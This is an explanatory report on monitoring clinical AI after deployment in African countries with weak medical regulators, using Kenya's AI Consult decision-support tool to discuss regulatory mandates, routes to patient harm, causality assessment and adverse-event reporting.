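# Monitoring clinical AI after deployment in countries with weak medical regulators

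## What does monitoring clinical AI require, and what do weak regulators lack?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform the diagnosis, treatment or referral of individual patients. Some of it is built into machines, such as the program in a heart monitor that flags a possible heart attack, and some is standalone, such as an application that marks suspected breast cancer on a scan. A newer kind uses a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers in free text. Much clinical AI is decision support, meaning that the software gives advice and a clinician makes the decision.

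Post-deployment monitoring means tracking a clinical AI tool's safety and performance in routine use and acting on the findings. Tests before launch cannot replace it. A trial lasts weeks or months and covers a limited number of patients, so it can easily miss a harm that affects one person in ten thousand. Developers (the organisations that build the tool or its underlying model) can also update the software frequently, and patients in a new country may differ from those whose records were used to develop the tool.

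Health systems already do similar work for medicines, called pharmacovigilance, which means detecting, assessing and preventing harm from drugs on the market. Kenya has had rules for this since 2022. *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules*, published by Kenya Law, defines pharmacovigilance in law and provides for an electronic system in which the national regulator collects reports of suspected drug reactions. Such arrangements are much less developed for clinical AI. The software has reached countries whose regulators have few staff, little data and sometimes no legal power over software, and it is often unclear who would notice harm or could stop it.

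### A consultation in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are staffed by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Doctors are scarce in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. The clinics' electronic record includes a decision support tool called AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a report of a randomised trial, describes how the tool works.

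Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a fever. The officer types the history, the examination and a planned prescription into the record. AI Consult automatically sends the note, without the child's name, to a large language model (in the trial, GPT-4o from the American company OpenAI). It then shows the officer green for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for critical concerns. The officer can follow all, some or none of the advice. The mother never sees the screen, and she leaves with some medicine after about eleven minutes.

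Two nights later the child is worse, and she goes to a hospital across town. The doctor there doesn't know that software was involved in the prescription, and nobody at the clinic knows that the child got worse. Neither place has all the evidence that could show whether the software's advice was wrong, the officer overrode correct advice, or the infection was so bad that it would have taken the same course anyway.

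### Detecting, reporting, assessing, acting

A case like this can lead to change only if somebody detects the possible harm, reports it, assesses it and acts on it.

Detecting harm starts with finding out what happened to patients after they left. An adverse event is harm to a patient during care, whether or not the tool caused it. Sick people suffer many such events anyway, so a count is of little use without the number of patients exposed to the tool. Twelve children returning with untreated pneumonia would be alarming among 300 consultations but might be unremarkable among 300,000. Monitors also need a record of which consultations had the tool switched on, which version was running and what appeared on the screen. Exposure is easier to establish in drug monitoring, since patients usually know that they took a pill.

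A nurse or parent who notices a possible problem needs somewhere to report it, and the form must include the right questions. A report of "wrong antibiotic" that doesn't mention AI Consult will be filed with ordinary prescribing errors, and no one will connect it with similar reports. People also need a reason to report, because a clinic may fear blame and a developer may fear losing sales. This is why device rules generally require manufacturers to pass on what they learn.

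The next step is to sort the signals. In drug safety, a signal is information suggesting a possible new harm that deserves investigation. Clinicians investigate it by making a causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that the product caused a given event. They need the patient's record, the advice given at the time, and some idea of what the officer would have done without it. With a language model, they may also need the developer to tell them whether the model has changed since.

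The response to a problem can be as small as rewording the instructions sent to the model with every note, or it can mean returning to an earlier version, no longer using the tool for some group of patients, or switching it off. Somebody must have the authority to order the change and the practical ability to carry it out in every clinic that uses the tool.

The AI Consult trial covered each of these steps. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The investigators reported serious adverse events within 48 hours to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent safety board. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians made the final judgement on cause, and the safety board could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. So this monitoring is feasible in a Nairobi clinic network, at least for a few months and with research staff. In ordinary use there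 are no research assistants, and people tend to assume that a regulator is doing the monitoring.

### Three shortages inside "limited capacity"

Official documents often attribute the failings of poorer regulators to limited capacity, a term that covers three different problems. A regulator may lack the legal mandate to deal with a product at all. It may have the mandate but lack the means, such as staff, data and testing. Or it may have both but lack leverage over a developer on another continent. These problems need different remedies, since new recruits do little for an agency that has no power to demand reports, and a law granting that power does nothing if no one is available to read them.

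### Legal mandate

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medicines and medical devices, determined that AI Consult fell outside the scope of its oversight, Agweyu and colleagues report. The researchers therefore filed no Kenyan equivalent of an "investigational device exemption", the American permission to test an unapproved device on patients. An ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission approved the trial, but they were reviewing a research study. The Board had no application to review, and so no occasion to require reports of harm after the study closed.

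Agweyu and colleagues give no reason for the Board's decision. A plausible one is that Kenya had little written law on the question. According to The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, the country previously regulated software under general device rules, with limited specific guidance.

That began to change in April 2026 with the Board's guideline on medical device software. The guideline treats software as a medical device in its own right and scales the requirements to the risk. It excludes most exercise, sleep and nutrition apps. For the software it covers, the developer's duties continue after approval. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) lists monitoring of real-world performance, yearly updates to the Board throughout the product's life, and version control good enough to trace an error back to the software and data behind it. Developers of systems that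 continue to learn must also have safeguards to detect anomalies and return to an earlier version.

It is less clear how firm these rules are. The Star reported the guideline as published, but Ouma, writing a few days earlier, called it a draft. In May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) described the Board as still drafting rules for AI tools. These reports may describe stages of one document or two separate efforts. It is also unclear whether the rules would now cover AI Consult. They plausibly would, because the tool comments on diagnoses and prescriptions, and the Board wants the strictest standards for software with a direct role in either.

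Rwanda and Nigeria have also written such rules. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) came out before Kenya's, and Nigeria's regulator, NAFDAC, sets out its own procedure in *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device SaMD in Nigeria*. The legal gap for devices in general has narrowed quickly. Among the 47 countries in the African Region of the World Health Organization (WHO), the share with an authority mandated to regulate medical devices rose from 51% in 2021 to 85% in 2025, or about 40 countries, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025). These authorities may not all oversee software, however. Kenya's Board already regulated devices when it placed AI Consult outside its scope.

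### Staff, data and testing

Regulatory mandates have spread faster than the work they are meant to permit. According to the same progress report, only 25 countries regularly carry out market surveillance of all medical products, and 40 of the 47 national regulators are not fully functional. The WHO Regional Office for Africa lists inadequate funding and limited capacity to regulate innovative products among the problems.

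*Medical device regulation and oversight in African countries* (Nasir, Molyneux and colleagues, 2023), a scoping review of 39 documents, found that regulators concentrated on the stage before sale. Even at that stage, according to one study in the review, staff had little training in testing and mainly read dossiers and checked certificates. After sale, oversight consisted largely of waiting for ad hoc reports of adverse events. Most countries had limited capacity to test batches of a product in the field and inadequate mechanisms for recalling defective ones. The literature described only Tanzania and Nigeria as having a way to collect reports of harm from medical technologies and announce recalls.

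The review's 39 documents date from 2003 to 2021, so some may describe agencies that have since improved. The documents are also all in English, and the review would omit a country with a decent system that nobody had written about. Still, only 25 countries did regular market surveillance in 2025, so a large overall improvement seems unlikely.

Testing is probably the part of regulating software that differs most from what these agencies know how to do. The method for testing medicines is familiar. In WHO surveys in 2019 and 2020, contracted laboratories fully tested 437 samples of antibiotics and antimalarials and found quality problems in 190. A laboratory can check a tablet against a known formula, but there is no such formula for good advice about a feverish child. To test clinical AI, a regulator would need test cases and clinicians to judge the answers, and it would have to repeat the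 tests whenever the model changed.

The regulator would also need data it does not hold. The deployer, which is the clinic network, hospital or ministry that puts the tool into use, holds the number of consultations and the stored advice. Without access to those records, the regulator cannot calculate a rate, however many reports it collects.

Capacity-building programmes reached at least 673 staff from 39 African regulators between 2018 and 2024, or roughly 17 per regulator over seven years, for medicines, vaccines and everything else. In Kenya, slides that the Pharmacy and Poisons Board (2026) presented in January listed AI and medical software among "emerging trends" and described the training of assessors and auditors as ongoing. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the Board's work on devices, told The Star in April that it had the capacity to verify software, had brought in new expertise and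 was hiring more technical staff. The newspaper gave no numbers, and it is not clear how many of the recruits will monitor products already in use rather than process applications.

### Leverage over developers abroad

Most medical devices in African countries are bought or donated from abroad. Regulators have some leverage over the manufacturers, since several countries require foreign companies to register a local representative, and import controls allow officials to stop a shipment. Factory inspections are rarer. Nasir and colleagues found records of only two countries, Ghana and Tanzania, inspecting foreign plants before approving a device. Regulators elsewhere commonly accept a certificate from a richer country's authority.

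Even these controls are weaker for software, because it doesn't pass through a port and its developer can change it overnight. With AI Consult, an inspector could reach the clinics and their records in Kenya, but the underlying language model belongs to OpenAI in California, and OpenAI decides when to change or retire it. The Board could order Penda to switch the tool off if it had the mandate, but it would probably depend on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what had changed in the model between March and April.

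Kenya's new guideline will require developers to show that the data they collect stay in Kenya and do not go to third parties, Wairimu told The Star, and the Board wants AI models trained on Kenyan data. A tool that sends notes to a foreign company's model, even with names removed, might not comply with the rule on third parties. A Kenyan clinic network also has little influence over how an American company trains a general-purpose model. The Board could insist on these terms and risk losing a tool that clinicians find useful, or it could make exceptions and lose some control. Regulators in large markets face the same choice, but developers are much more likely to adapt for them.

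### WHO's maturity levels

WHO grades national regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, but the grade does not show which of them could oversee clinical AI. WHO began such assessments in 1997 with indicators for vaccine regulation, according to PAHO's *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*. The current version has more than 250 indicators, according to *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*, a WHO press release carried by allAfrica. They cover marketing authorisation, licensing, inspection, laboratory testing, oversight of clinical trials, pharmacovigilance and market surveillance. Each regulator receives a maturity level from 1 to 4. The last column below gives the WHO Regional Office for Africa's July 2025 count for its 47 countries, two of which had no data.

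| Maturity level | Meaning | Regulators in WHO's African Region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 37 |
| 2 | An evolving system that performs essential functions in part | 1 |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | 7 |
| 4 | An advanced system focused on continuous improvement | none listed |

Ethiopia, then the only country at level 2, rose to level 3 later in 2025. WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* reports that in August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country at that level, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. (WHO places Egypt in a different region, so its totals for the African region are one lower.) Kenya is not yet on the list, but in mid-2026 it was aiming for level 3 by December, according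 to Beja's *Kenya in a drive to attain WHO medicine production level*. African health ministers have since endorsed a strategy for 2026 to 2035 that aims to bring more regulators up to level 3, though most countries are still building basic capacity, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*.

These ratings cover medicines and vaccines, so they do not show that a regulator can oversee software. A level 3 agency has staff who know how to receive and follow up safety reports, and some of that skill ought to carry over. But South Africa kept its level 3 status for vaccines in the same round that promoted Mozambique, and in September 2025 its regulator had still not begun registering medical devices, which regulations from 2016 require.

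WHO published a separate benchmarking tool for medical devices only in December 2024. The tool has 250 sub-indicators, according to *WHO Regulatory Updates* (Sillo, 2025), and 44 of them concern surveillance after a product reaches the market, more than for any other function except the general framework of the national system. Few countries have been assessed with it. WHO formally assessed Nigeria in November 2024, and the Nigerian regulator, NAFDAC (2026), described level 3 as its objective. *Update from the World Health Organization* (Prat, 2025) announced help for seven African countries to assess themselves, with surveillance after sale as one of three subjects, and *World Health Organization Update* (Prat, 2026) reported that Senegal had completed an assisted self-assessment that September.

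In March, WHO (2026) announced that Singapore had become the first country to reach level 4 for devices. WHO's definition of a device includes software, but its examples were thermometers, blood pressure monitors, diagnostic tests and surgical tools. An agency could regulate such products well and still have little experience with a language model whose advice can change from one version to the next.

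## How does harm from clinical AI reach a patient, and how can it be traced?

Decision support harms patients indirectly, through a series of steps. Someone records data, the tool turns the data into an output, a clinician makes a decision with or without reading the output, and the patient gets a treatment or goes without one. An error can enter at any step, and the people involved in later steps may catch it or let it through.

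With AI Consult, the chain starts with what the clinical officer types. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda Health and OpenAI, describes how the software works. Whenever the officer moves on from an important field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything typed so far to the language model, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines and some examples of notes that deserve green, yellow or red. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore, and green shows a tick. The model cannot hear a cough or count breaths, so if the officer mistypes a measurement, it may give advice that fits the notes but not the patient.

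### Routes to harm

The most obvious route is a wrong recommendation that the clinician follows. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed records from 16 Kenyan clinics, made in 2024 when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. The model occasionally made things up, most often by misreading an acronym or a drug name. Such a mistake could hurt a patient, because "MS", for example, can stand for morphine sulphate or magnesium sulphate, which are not interchangeable. Clinicians did not filter out all the bad advice, since 67 of 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. Those notes cannot show how many patients were harmed as a result.

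False reassurance leaves less of a trace. Suppose the two-year-old in Nairobi has early pneumonia. The officer records a cough, a fever and 52 breaths a minute, which is fast for that age and a standard warning sign, but diagnoses a cold and prescribes paracetamol. AI Consult shows green. An officer who was unsure may take the green result as a second opinion and send the child home.

This case is invented. Documented ones are hard to find, partly because nobody has a reason to review a visit that received a green tick. The mechanism has some experimental support. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography study in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected help from AI. Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's patient safety reports where AI Consult's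 advice "actively caused harm", but a tick beside a missed pneumonia might not count as active harm.

Patients can also be harmed when clinicians ignore sound advice. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and Penda's notes describe many cases in which the officer did not act on correct, usable feedback. According to the news site iAfrica, two patients died during the later study by Penda and OpenAI, and both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. Penda had given the tool to only about half of its clinicians at that point, so anyone investigating such a death would first have to check whether an alert had appeared.

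Officers sometimes stop reading alerts because too many are useless, and the cause may be the system's setup rather than the model. During testing, Penda discovered a fault in the rules that trigger a review. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while an officer was typing, the click to acknowledge it set off a review of the unfinished text. This could produce another inappropriate red alert, and then another. Engineers changed the trigger. Penda also found that gaps in the patient's history were setting off too many red alerts, so it chose a more lenient threshold. That was probably sensible, but it also makes false reassurance more likely.

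### Loss of skill

A tool can also do harm when it is switched off, if clinicians who have used it for months have become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

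The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. For more than a third of the patients, the reason for the examination is unknown. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the rate before it arrived. This could mean that the doctors lost skill and the software only partly made up for it, but a change in patients or workload that lowered every rate would explain it equally well.

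A Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in polyp detection. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after. This may be compatible with the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary dependence could therefore appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. Some of the less experienced Norwegians also did very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the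 Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling.

It is hard to say what this means for clinical officers, whose work is much more varied than looking for polyps. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's initial response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had AI Consult. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning, which may be true, but officers may also have learned to write notes that the tool accepts. Penda could tell these explanations apart by switching the tool off on some days, as the Polish centres did, and having physicians judge the care.

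### Why a drug is easier to monitor

Drug safety is the natural model for tracing these harms, but drugs are easier to trace. A tablet has a fixed composition and a batch number on its box, so if one batch is bad, officials can find the rest of it. AI Consult combines a model, instructions, a summary of guidelines and rules about when to run, and any of these can change without the others. Penda designed it so that one model could easily replace another. Two children who visit the same clinic a month apart may therefore get advice from effectively different products with the same name.

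Harm from clinical AI also looks different from harm caused by a drug. A drug reaction often adds something new to the patient's condition, such as a rash or jaundice, and a doctor may recognise it. When software misses a child's pneumonia, the illness looks like any other pneumonia, and nothing in the child's lungs shows that software was involved. Drug safety has a partial precedent in vaccine failure. If a clinic lets a vaccine get too warm and a vaccinated child then catches the disease, the illness looks the same as in any other child, yet under WHO's rules on vaccine safety the failure counts as the result of a handling error.

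Advice from clinical AI affects a patient only if a clinician accepts it, whereas a drug acts on the body whatever the prescriber thinks of it. After a bad outcome, the developer can therefore say that the clinician made the decision, and the clinician can say that the tool indicated no problem.

### Adapting pharmacovigilance to AI

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, argue that AI monitoring can still borrow a good deal from drug safety. The word in their title is a 2021 coinage for the monitoring of harm from algorithms in healthcare. They would carry over five practices:

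- Evaluation would continue after approval, with data from other hospitals and later periods, and would lead to regular safety updates like those that drug companies write.
- Anyone in contact with a tool, including patients, could report a suspected "adverse AI-system reaction". The report would give the version, the hardware, the way the system processed the data, and the events that led up to the error.
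- Hospitals would use the same terms for data and models, so that analysts could match reports of the same fault.
- Investigators would look for the cause of an error as well as counting errors.
- Each tool would come with a document listing its known adverse events by frequency and seriousness, along with any groups of patients for whom nobody has tested it.

When doctors suspect that a drug caused a reaction, they can sometimes stop it to see whether the reaction goes away (dechallenge) or give it again to see whether the reaction returns (rechallenge). As an equivalent for software, Balendran and colleagues propose trying to reproduce the error and then testing the parts of the system to find the one responsible. Unlike rechallenge, this can be repeated without risk to anyone. An investigator can send the child's stored note to the model a hundred times and count the green ticks. However,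 the test requires that the same version of the model still exists, and it can't show what the officer would have done without the tick.

Balendran and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the analogy besides the ease of updating software. A tool's performance depends on the clinic's workflow and other computer systems as well as on the patients. Investigators need access to patients' records, which raises privacy problems that de-identified drug data mostly avoids. There are also a great many models that nobody has validated to a common standard.

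Some difficulties are specific to places like Nairobi. A nurse there is unlikely to know what hardware the tool runs on or how it processes data, or to think of filing a report on GitHub, the programmers' platform that the proposal suggests for non-sensitive data. A list of adverse events by frequency needs a denominator, which the regulator may not have. More fundamentally, the search for causes begins only once somebody has detected an error, and nobody has detected the error in the case of the child with the green tick.

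### Did the tool cause the harm?

Suppose somebody does report the child. For a single report of a suspected drug reaction, assessors can use the WHO-UMC system, which UMC's *Clinical assessment* describes as a practical tool. (UMC is the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with WHO on drug safety.) Its six categories are certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional and unassessable. "Conditional" means the assessor is waiting for more data, and "unassessable" means the information is inadequate and nobody can complete it. The assessor chooses among the other four by considering whether the timing fits, whether the patient's illness or another medicine could explain the event, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug.

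The timing fits, since the child got worse within two days. But the infection alone is enough to explain the decline, and assessors can't test the link as they would by stopping a drug, because switching off AI Consult will not cure the infection. An assessor could rate the case "possible" at best, and a strict one would choose "unlikely". Other missed diagnoses would be rated similarly, so a national database could contain hundreds of genuine cases, nearly all marked as doubtful.

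The scheme for vaccines comes closer to what is needed, because it separates faults in the product from errors in its use. Under WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), assessors check that they have enough information, fill in a checklist, follow an algorithm and classify the event. An event that is consistent with a causal link may be attributed to the vaccine itself, a quality defect, an error in handling, prescribing or giving the vaccine, or a stress response to the injection. Other events are indeterminate, coincidental or, if key facts are missing, unclassifiable.

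Taken literally, this scheme also fails the child. The first item on the checklist is whether there is strong evidence of another cause. The child had an infection, so the algorithm points to "coincidental". But before they reach the checklist, assessors have to write down exactly what they suspect the vaccine of causing. For AI Consult, they could ask whether the green tick delayed treatment for pneumonia, instead of whether the tool caused the pneumonia. The presence of an infection would not settle that question. WHO's definition of a direct cause, a factor without which the effect would not occur, could cover a delay of this kind.

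The classes help answer that question. If the note contained the 52 breaths a minute and the tool regularly shows green for such notes, the fault lies in the product's design. If only the version running that week does so, the case resembles a bad batch of vaccine, and Penda should return to an earlier version. If the officer typed 25 instead of 52, it was an error in use. The boundaries between the classes are less clear than for vaccines. Penda writes the instructions and OpenAI makes the model, and people could argue about whether a lenient threshold is a design choice or a defect.

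Assessors should be wary of classifying harm as "error in use". WHO recommends training in response to such errors, which makes sense for a nurse who mixed a vaccine with the wrong liquid. But if many officers become less careful when they see a green tick, the tool's design is at least partly to blame, and training them may not solve the problem.

Even a complete investigation may not establish what the officer would have done without AI Consult. The officer had diagnosed a cold and might have sent the child home anyway, in which case the tool failed to prevent a mistake but did not cause it. A single case can rarely show which happened. WHO separates the question of whether a vaccine can cause an event, which requires population studies, from whether it did so in one person. When the population evidence is unclear, the individual case often remains indeterminate. UMC also applies the Bradford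 Hill criteria, which include the strength of an association and whether different studies agree, to groups of cases rather than single ones. "Indeterminate" is probably the fairest classification for the case of the child in Nairobi.

That verdict can change. Before 2010, assessors would have classed a case of narcolepsy after Pandemrix, a pandemic influenza vaccine, as coincidental or indeterminate. Once researchers had established a link, the same case counted as a likely reaction to the vaccine. Assessors can revise a verdict only if somebody has kept the details of the case.

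### The records an assessor needs

| Record | What it would help to settle in the child's case |
| --- | --- |
| Input: the note exactly as the software sent it, with the time | Whether the model received the fast breathing rate or a typing error |
| Output: the colour, reason and suggested action, and whether they appeared on the screen | Whether the officer really saw green, and at what stage of the visit |
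| Version: the model, instructions, thresholds and trigger rules in use that day | Whether investigators can repeat the result, and which other patients had the same version |
| Clinician's action: edits, acknowledged alerts, diagnosis and prescription, with times | Whether the officer had settled on a cold before the tick appeared |
| Outcome: the hospital's findings and the date | Whether the child probably had pneumonia at the time of the clinic visit |

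The times matter because AI Consult reviews a note at several points in one visit, and the finished record might show a diagnosis and a green tick without showing which came first. Storing the sequence is feasible. When Penda audited 100 visits with the first version of the tool, its reviewers had the note as it stood before the tool responded, the response and the final note. A clinic network and its software supplier could keep the first four records in the table themselves, except for details of the model that only its developer knows. The outcome is recorded at a hospital across town, and the clinic will learn of it only if somebody sends a report or telephones the mother.

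## Would reports from clinicians and patients reveal the harm?

Regulators usually learn of harm in hospitals through spontaneous reporting, in which they rely on clinicians, patients or companies to report suspected harm. This is cheap and in principle covers every product and every patient. A report about the feverish child in Nairobi would depend on the doctor at the hospital across town, who would have to suspect that something had gone wrong at the clinic and take the trouble to write it down.

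### From the bedside to VigiBase

*Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025) describes how reporting works for medicines in Uganda. A health worker who suspects a drug reaction fills in a paper form. Local officers collect the forms and take them to the National Pharmacovigilance Centre, where staff enter them into the national database. Health workers can also use a web form or a smartphone app called Med Safety, and those reports go straight to the centre.

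Staff at the centre check each report and forward it to VigiBase, WHO's global database. In Sierra Leone they use VigiFlow, a web-based system linked to VigiBase (Jalloh, Abiri and colleagues, *Trends and Patterns of Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Sierra Leone*, 2026). If the event is serious, a national committee of experts usually judges whether the suspected product caused it. Somebody should then search the accumulated reports for safety signals.

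Countries often collect reports without analysing them. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 people from 34 countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. All 50 said that their country had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 27 reported procedures for detecting signals and 14 for weighing a product's benefits against its risks. Half did not know what proportion of the reports had been analysed.

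Most regulators in the survey acted on safety mainly by following decisions made in richer countries. That works tolerably well for a medicine sold worldwide. But Penda wrote AI Consult's instructions and chose its thresholds for its own clinics, so a foreign regulator is unlikely to find a fault in them first.

More than 160 countries send reports to VigiBase. In August 2022, Menang and colleagues counted 32.2 million reports, of which 463,052 (1.4%) came from low- and middle-income countries. That share is probably too low, because *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) attributes 4.1% of reports to WHO's South-East Asia Region alone, which includes India and has no high-income members. The figures for Africa are more consistent.

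| Date | Reports in VigiBase | From Africa | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2015 | 11.8 million | 103,499 | 0.9% |
| August 2022 | 32.2 million | 303,196 | 0.9% |
| October 2023 | 36.5 million | 415,688 | 1.1% |
| End of 2025 | 42.4 million | no count published | 1.6% |

The last percentage excludes reports on COVID-19 vaccines, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The total number of reports African countries had sent roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2023, but their share hardly rose because other countries were also reporting much more. About one in seven of the world's people live in WHO's African Region.

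Much of the African growth also came from vaccination. Vaccines accounted for 6.9% of the region's reports before 2015 and 34.0% afterwards, even excluding COVID-19 vaccines. Health workers on a vaccination campaign give one product to thousands of people in a few days. They are often told to look out for reactions, which nobody is told to do in an ordinary consultation about a cough.

### Few reports, with many gaps

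In Sierra Leone, the national centre received 3,381 reports from 2008 to 2022, about 225 a year. Two deworming drugs and the vaccines against cholera and yellow fever made up nearly two thirds of the suspected medicines. Jalloh and colleagues link this to mass campaigns with active reporting policies, so even this small total overstates how much clinicians report unprompted. Only four reports listed hypertension as the reason for treatment, although more than half listed no reason.

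Many of the reports would be hard to assess. The dose was missing from 39% and the time between treatment and reaction from 35%. VigiFlow gives each report a completeness score from 0 to 1, and only 28% scored above 0.8. But Sierra Leone's mean score of 0.65 is well above the 0.38 that Panajotovikj and Mestres give for all VigiBase reports since 2015. Incomplete reports are therefore a problem for spontaneous reporting everywhere, and more training in Freetown is unlikely to eliminate them.

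Few of Sierra Leone's reports came from patients. Consumers sent 80 of them (2.4%), whereas consumers sent about 41% of the VigiBase reports in which the type of reporter is known.

In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, Zakumumpa, Ndagije and colleagues (2025) spoke to 42 health workers and 56 patients at HIV clinics in 12 Ugandan facilities to find out why reports are poor. The clinics had recently switched most patients to a new drug, dolutegravir. Lack of feedback probably discouraged reporting most. One health worker had reported several cases of lost libido to the regulator, saw no effect and stopped reporting. Another had waited two months for a reply and had long since dealt with the patient's problem.

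Workload also discouraged reporting, since a clinician with a hundred people in the queue does not want to start a form with more than 18 fields. Some health workers also feared what a report might show about them, because the form includes the reporter's name, telephone number and facility. A senior pharmacist confirmed that this fear had some basis. When his colleagues looked into reported reactions, they found that some were caused by prescribing errors, such as giving the tuberculosis drug isoniazid without the vitamin that protects the nerves.

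Some patients hid side effects because they thought dolutegravir worked better than the alternative and did not want to be switched. Many collected six months of medicine at a time, and by the next visit they could no longer say when a symptom had started. All the patients in the discussion groups had reported a reaction in the previous year, so the study did not include those who had never told anyone about theirs.

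Most of these obstacles would be at least as serious for AI Consult. To report that a green tick misled him, an officer would have to admit that he missed a case of pneumonia. Clinicians in Uganda had stopped reporting high blood sugar because everybody already knew that dolutegravir could cause it. Similarly, officers who have learned to ignore a certain kind of unhelpful alert will probably keep ignoring it rather than report it.

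### What an app and training changed

Kiguba and colleagues tested whether a more convenient way to report would help. They randomly assigned Ugandan health facilities that treated HIV to two groups and analysed 367 of them. Pharmacists trained health workers in both groups to report reactions by the usual methods, and in one group they also introduced the Med Safety app. Both groups received posters, and monthly reminders for the first six months. Half of the facilities were in the trial for more than three years.

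Facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 person-months (one person-month is one patient taking dolutegravir for one month), compared with 5.9 in the other group. The rate ratio was 1.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 2.37. The benefit was still present after two years, whereas the effect of an Australian reporting tool built into pharmacy software had diminished within one year.

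However, most of the extra reports were about non-serious reactions. Reports of these roughly doubled, while reports of serious reactions went from 3.2 to 4.0 per 100,000 person-months, a difference that could easily be due to chance (rate ratio 1.22, 0.83 to 1.78). Kiguba and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to report serious reactions whatever the method. Another possibility is that an app does not remove the obstacles to reporting a serious case, such as fear of blame. Reports of serious reactions often lacked the date of onset, the outcome or the date when the patient started the medicine.

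The rates also remained very low. A facility with 900 patients on dolutegravir, about the median number, would send one report every ten or eleven months with the app and one every nineteen months without it. In practice, a few facilities sent a great many reports, and 56% sent none during the trial.

The effect of training is harder to judge because both groups received it. By the middle of the trial, reports were arriving at three times the expected rate, perhaps partly because of the training and reminders. Kiguba and colleagues cite studies elsewhere in which an educational programme doubled reporting and combined programmes raised it up to fourteenfold. Increases this large are easier to reach when the starting rate is close to zero.

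Even a few reports can be useful. Menang and colleagues mention two signals that African countries have published in recent years, involuntary movements after a malaria treatment in Eritrea and high blood sugar in Ugandans taking dolutegravir. In both cases, clinicians could see or measure the change and knew which drug the patient was taking. When an AI tool misses a pneumonia, clinicians have no comparable change to see or measure, and they don't know which patients the tool assessed.

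### How analysts look for a signal

When a database has too many reports to read one by one, analysts look for combinations of product and event that are reported unusually often. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. The figures below are for an imaginary national database of 10,000 reports.

| | High blood sugar | Any other event | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New HIV drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
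| All other medicines | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

High blood sugar appears in 20 of the 200 reports on the new drug (10%) and in 98 of the 9,800 reports on all other medicines (1%). The ratio of these rates is 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.3 to 15.8. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a combination of drug and reaction as a statistical signal if it has at least five reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this one would qualify.

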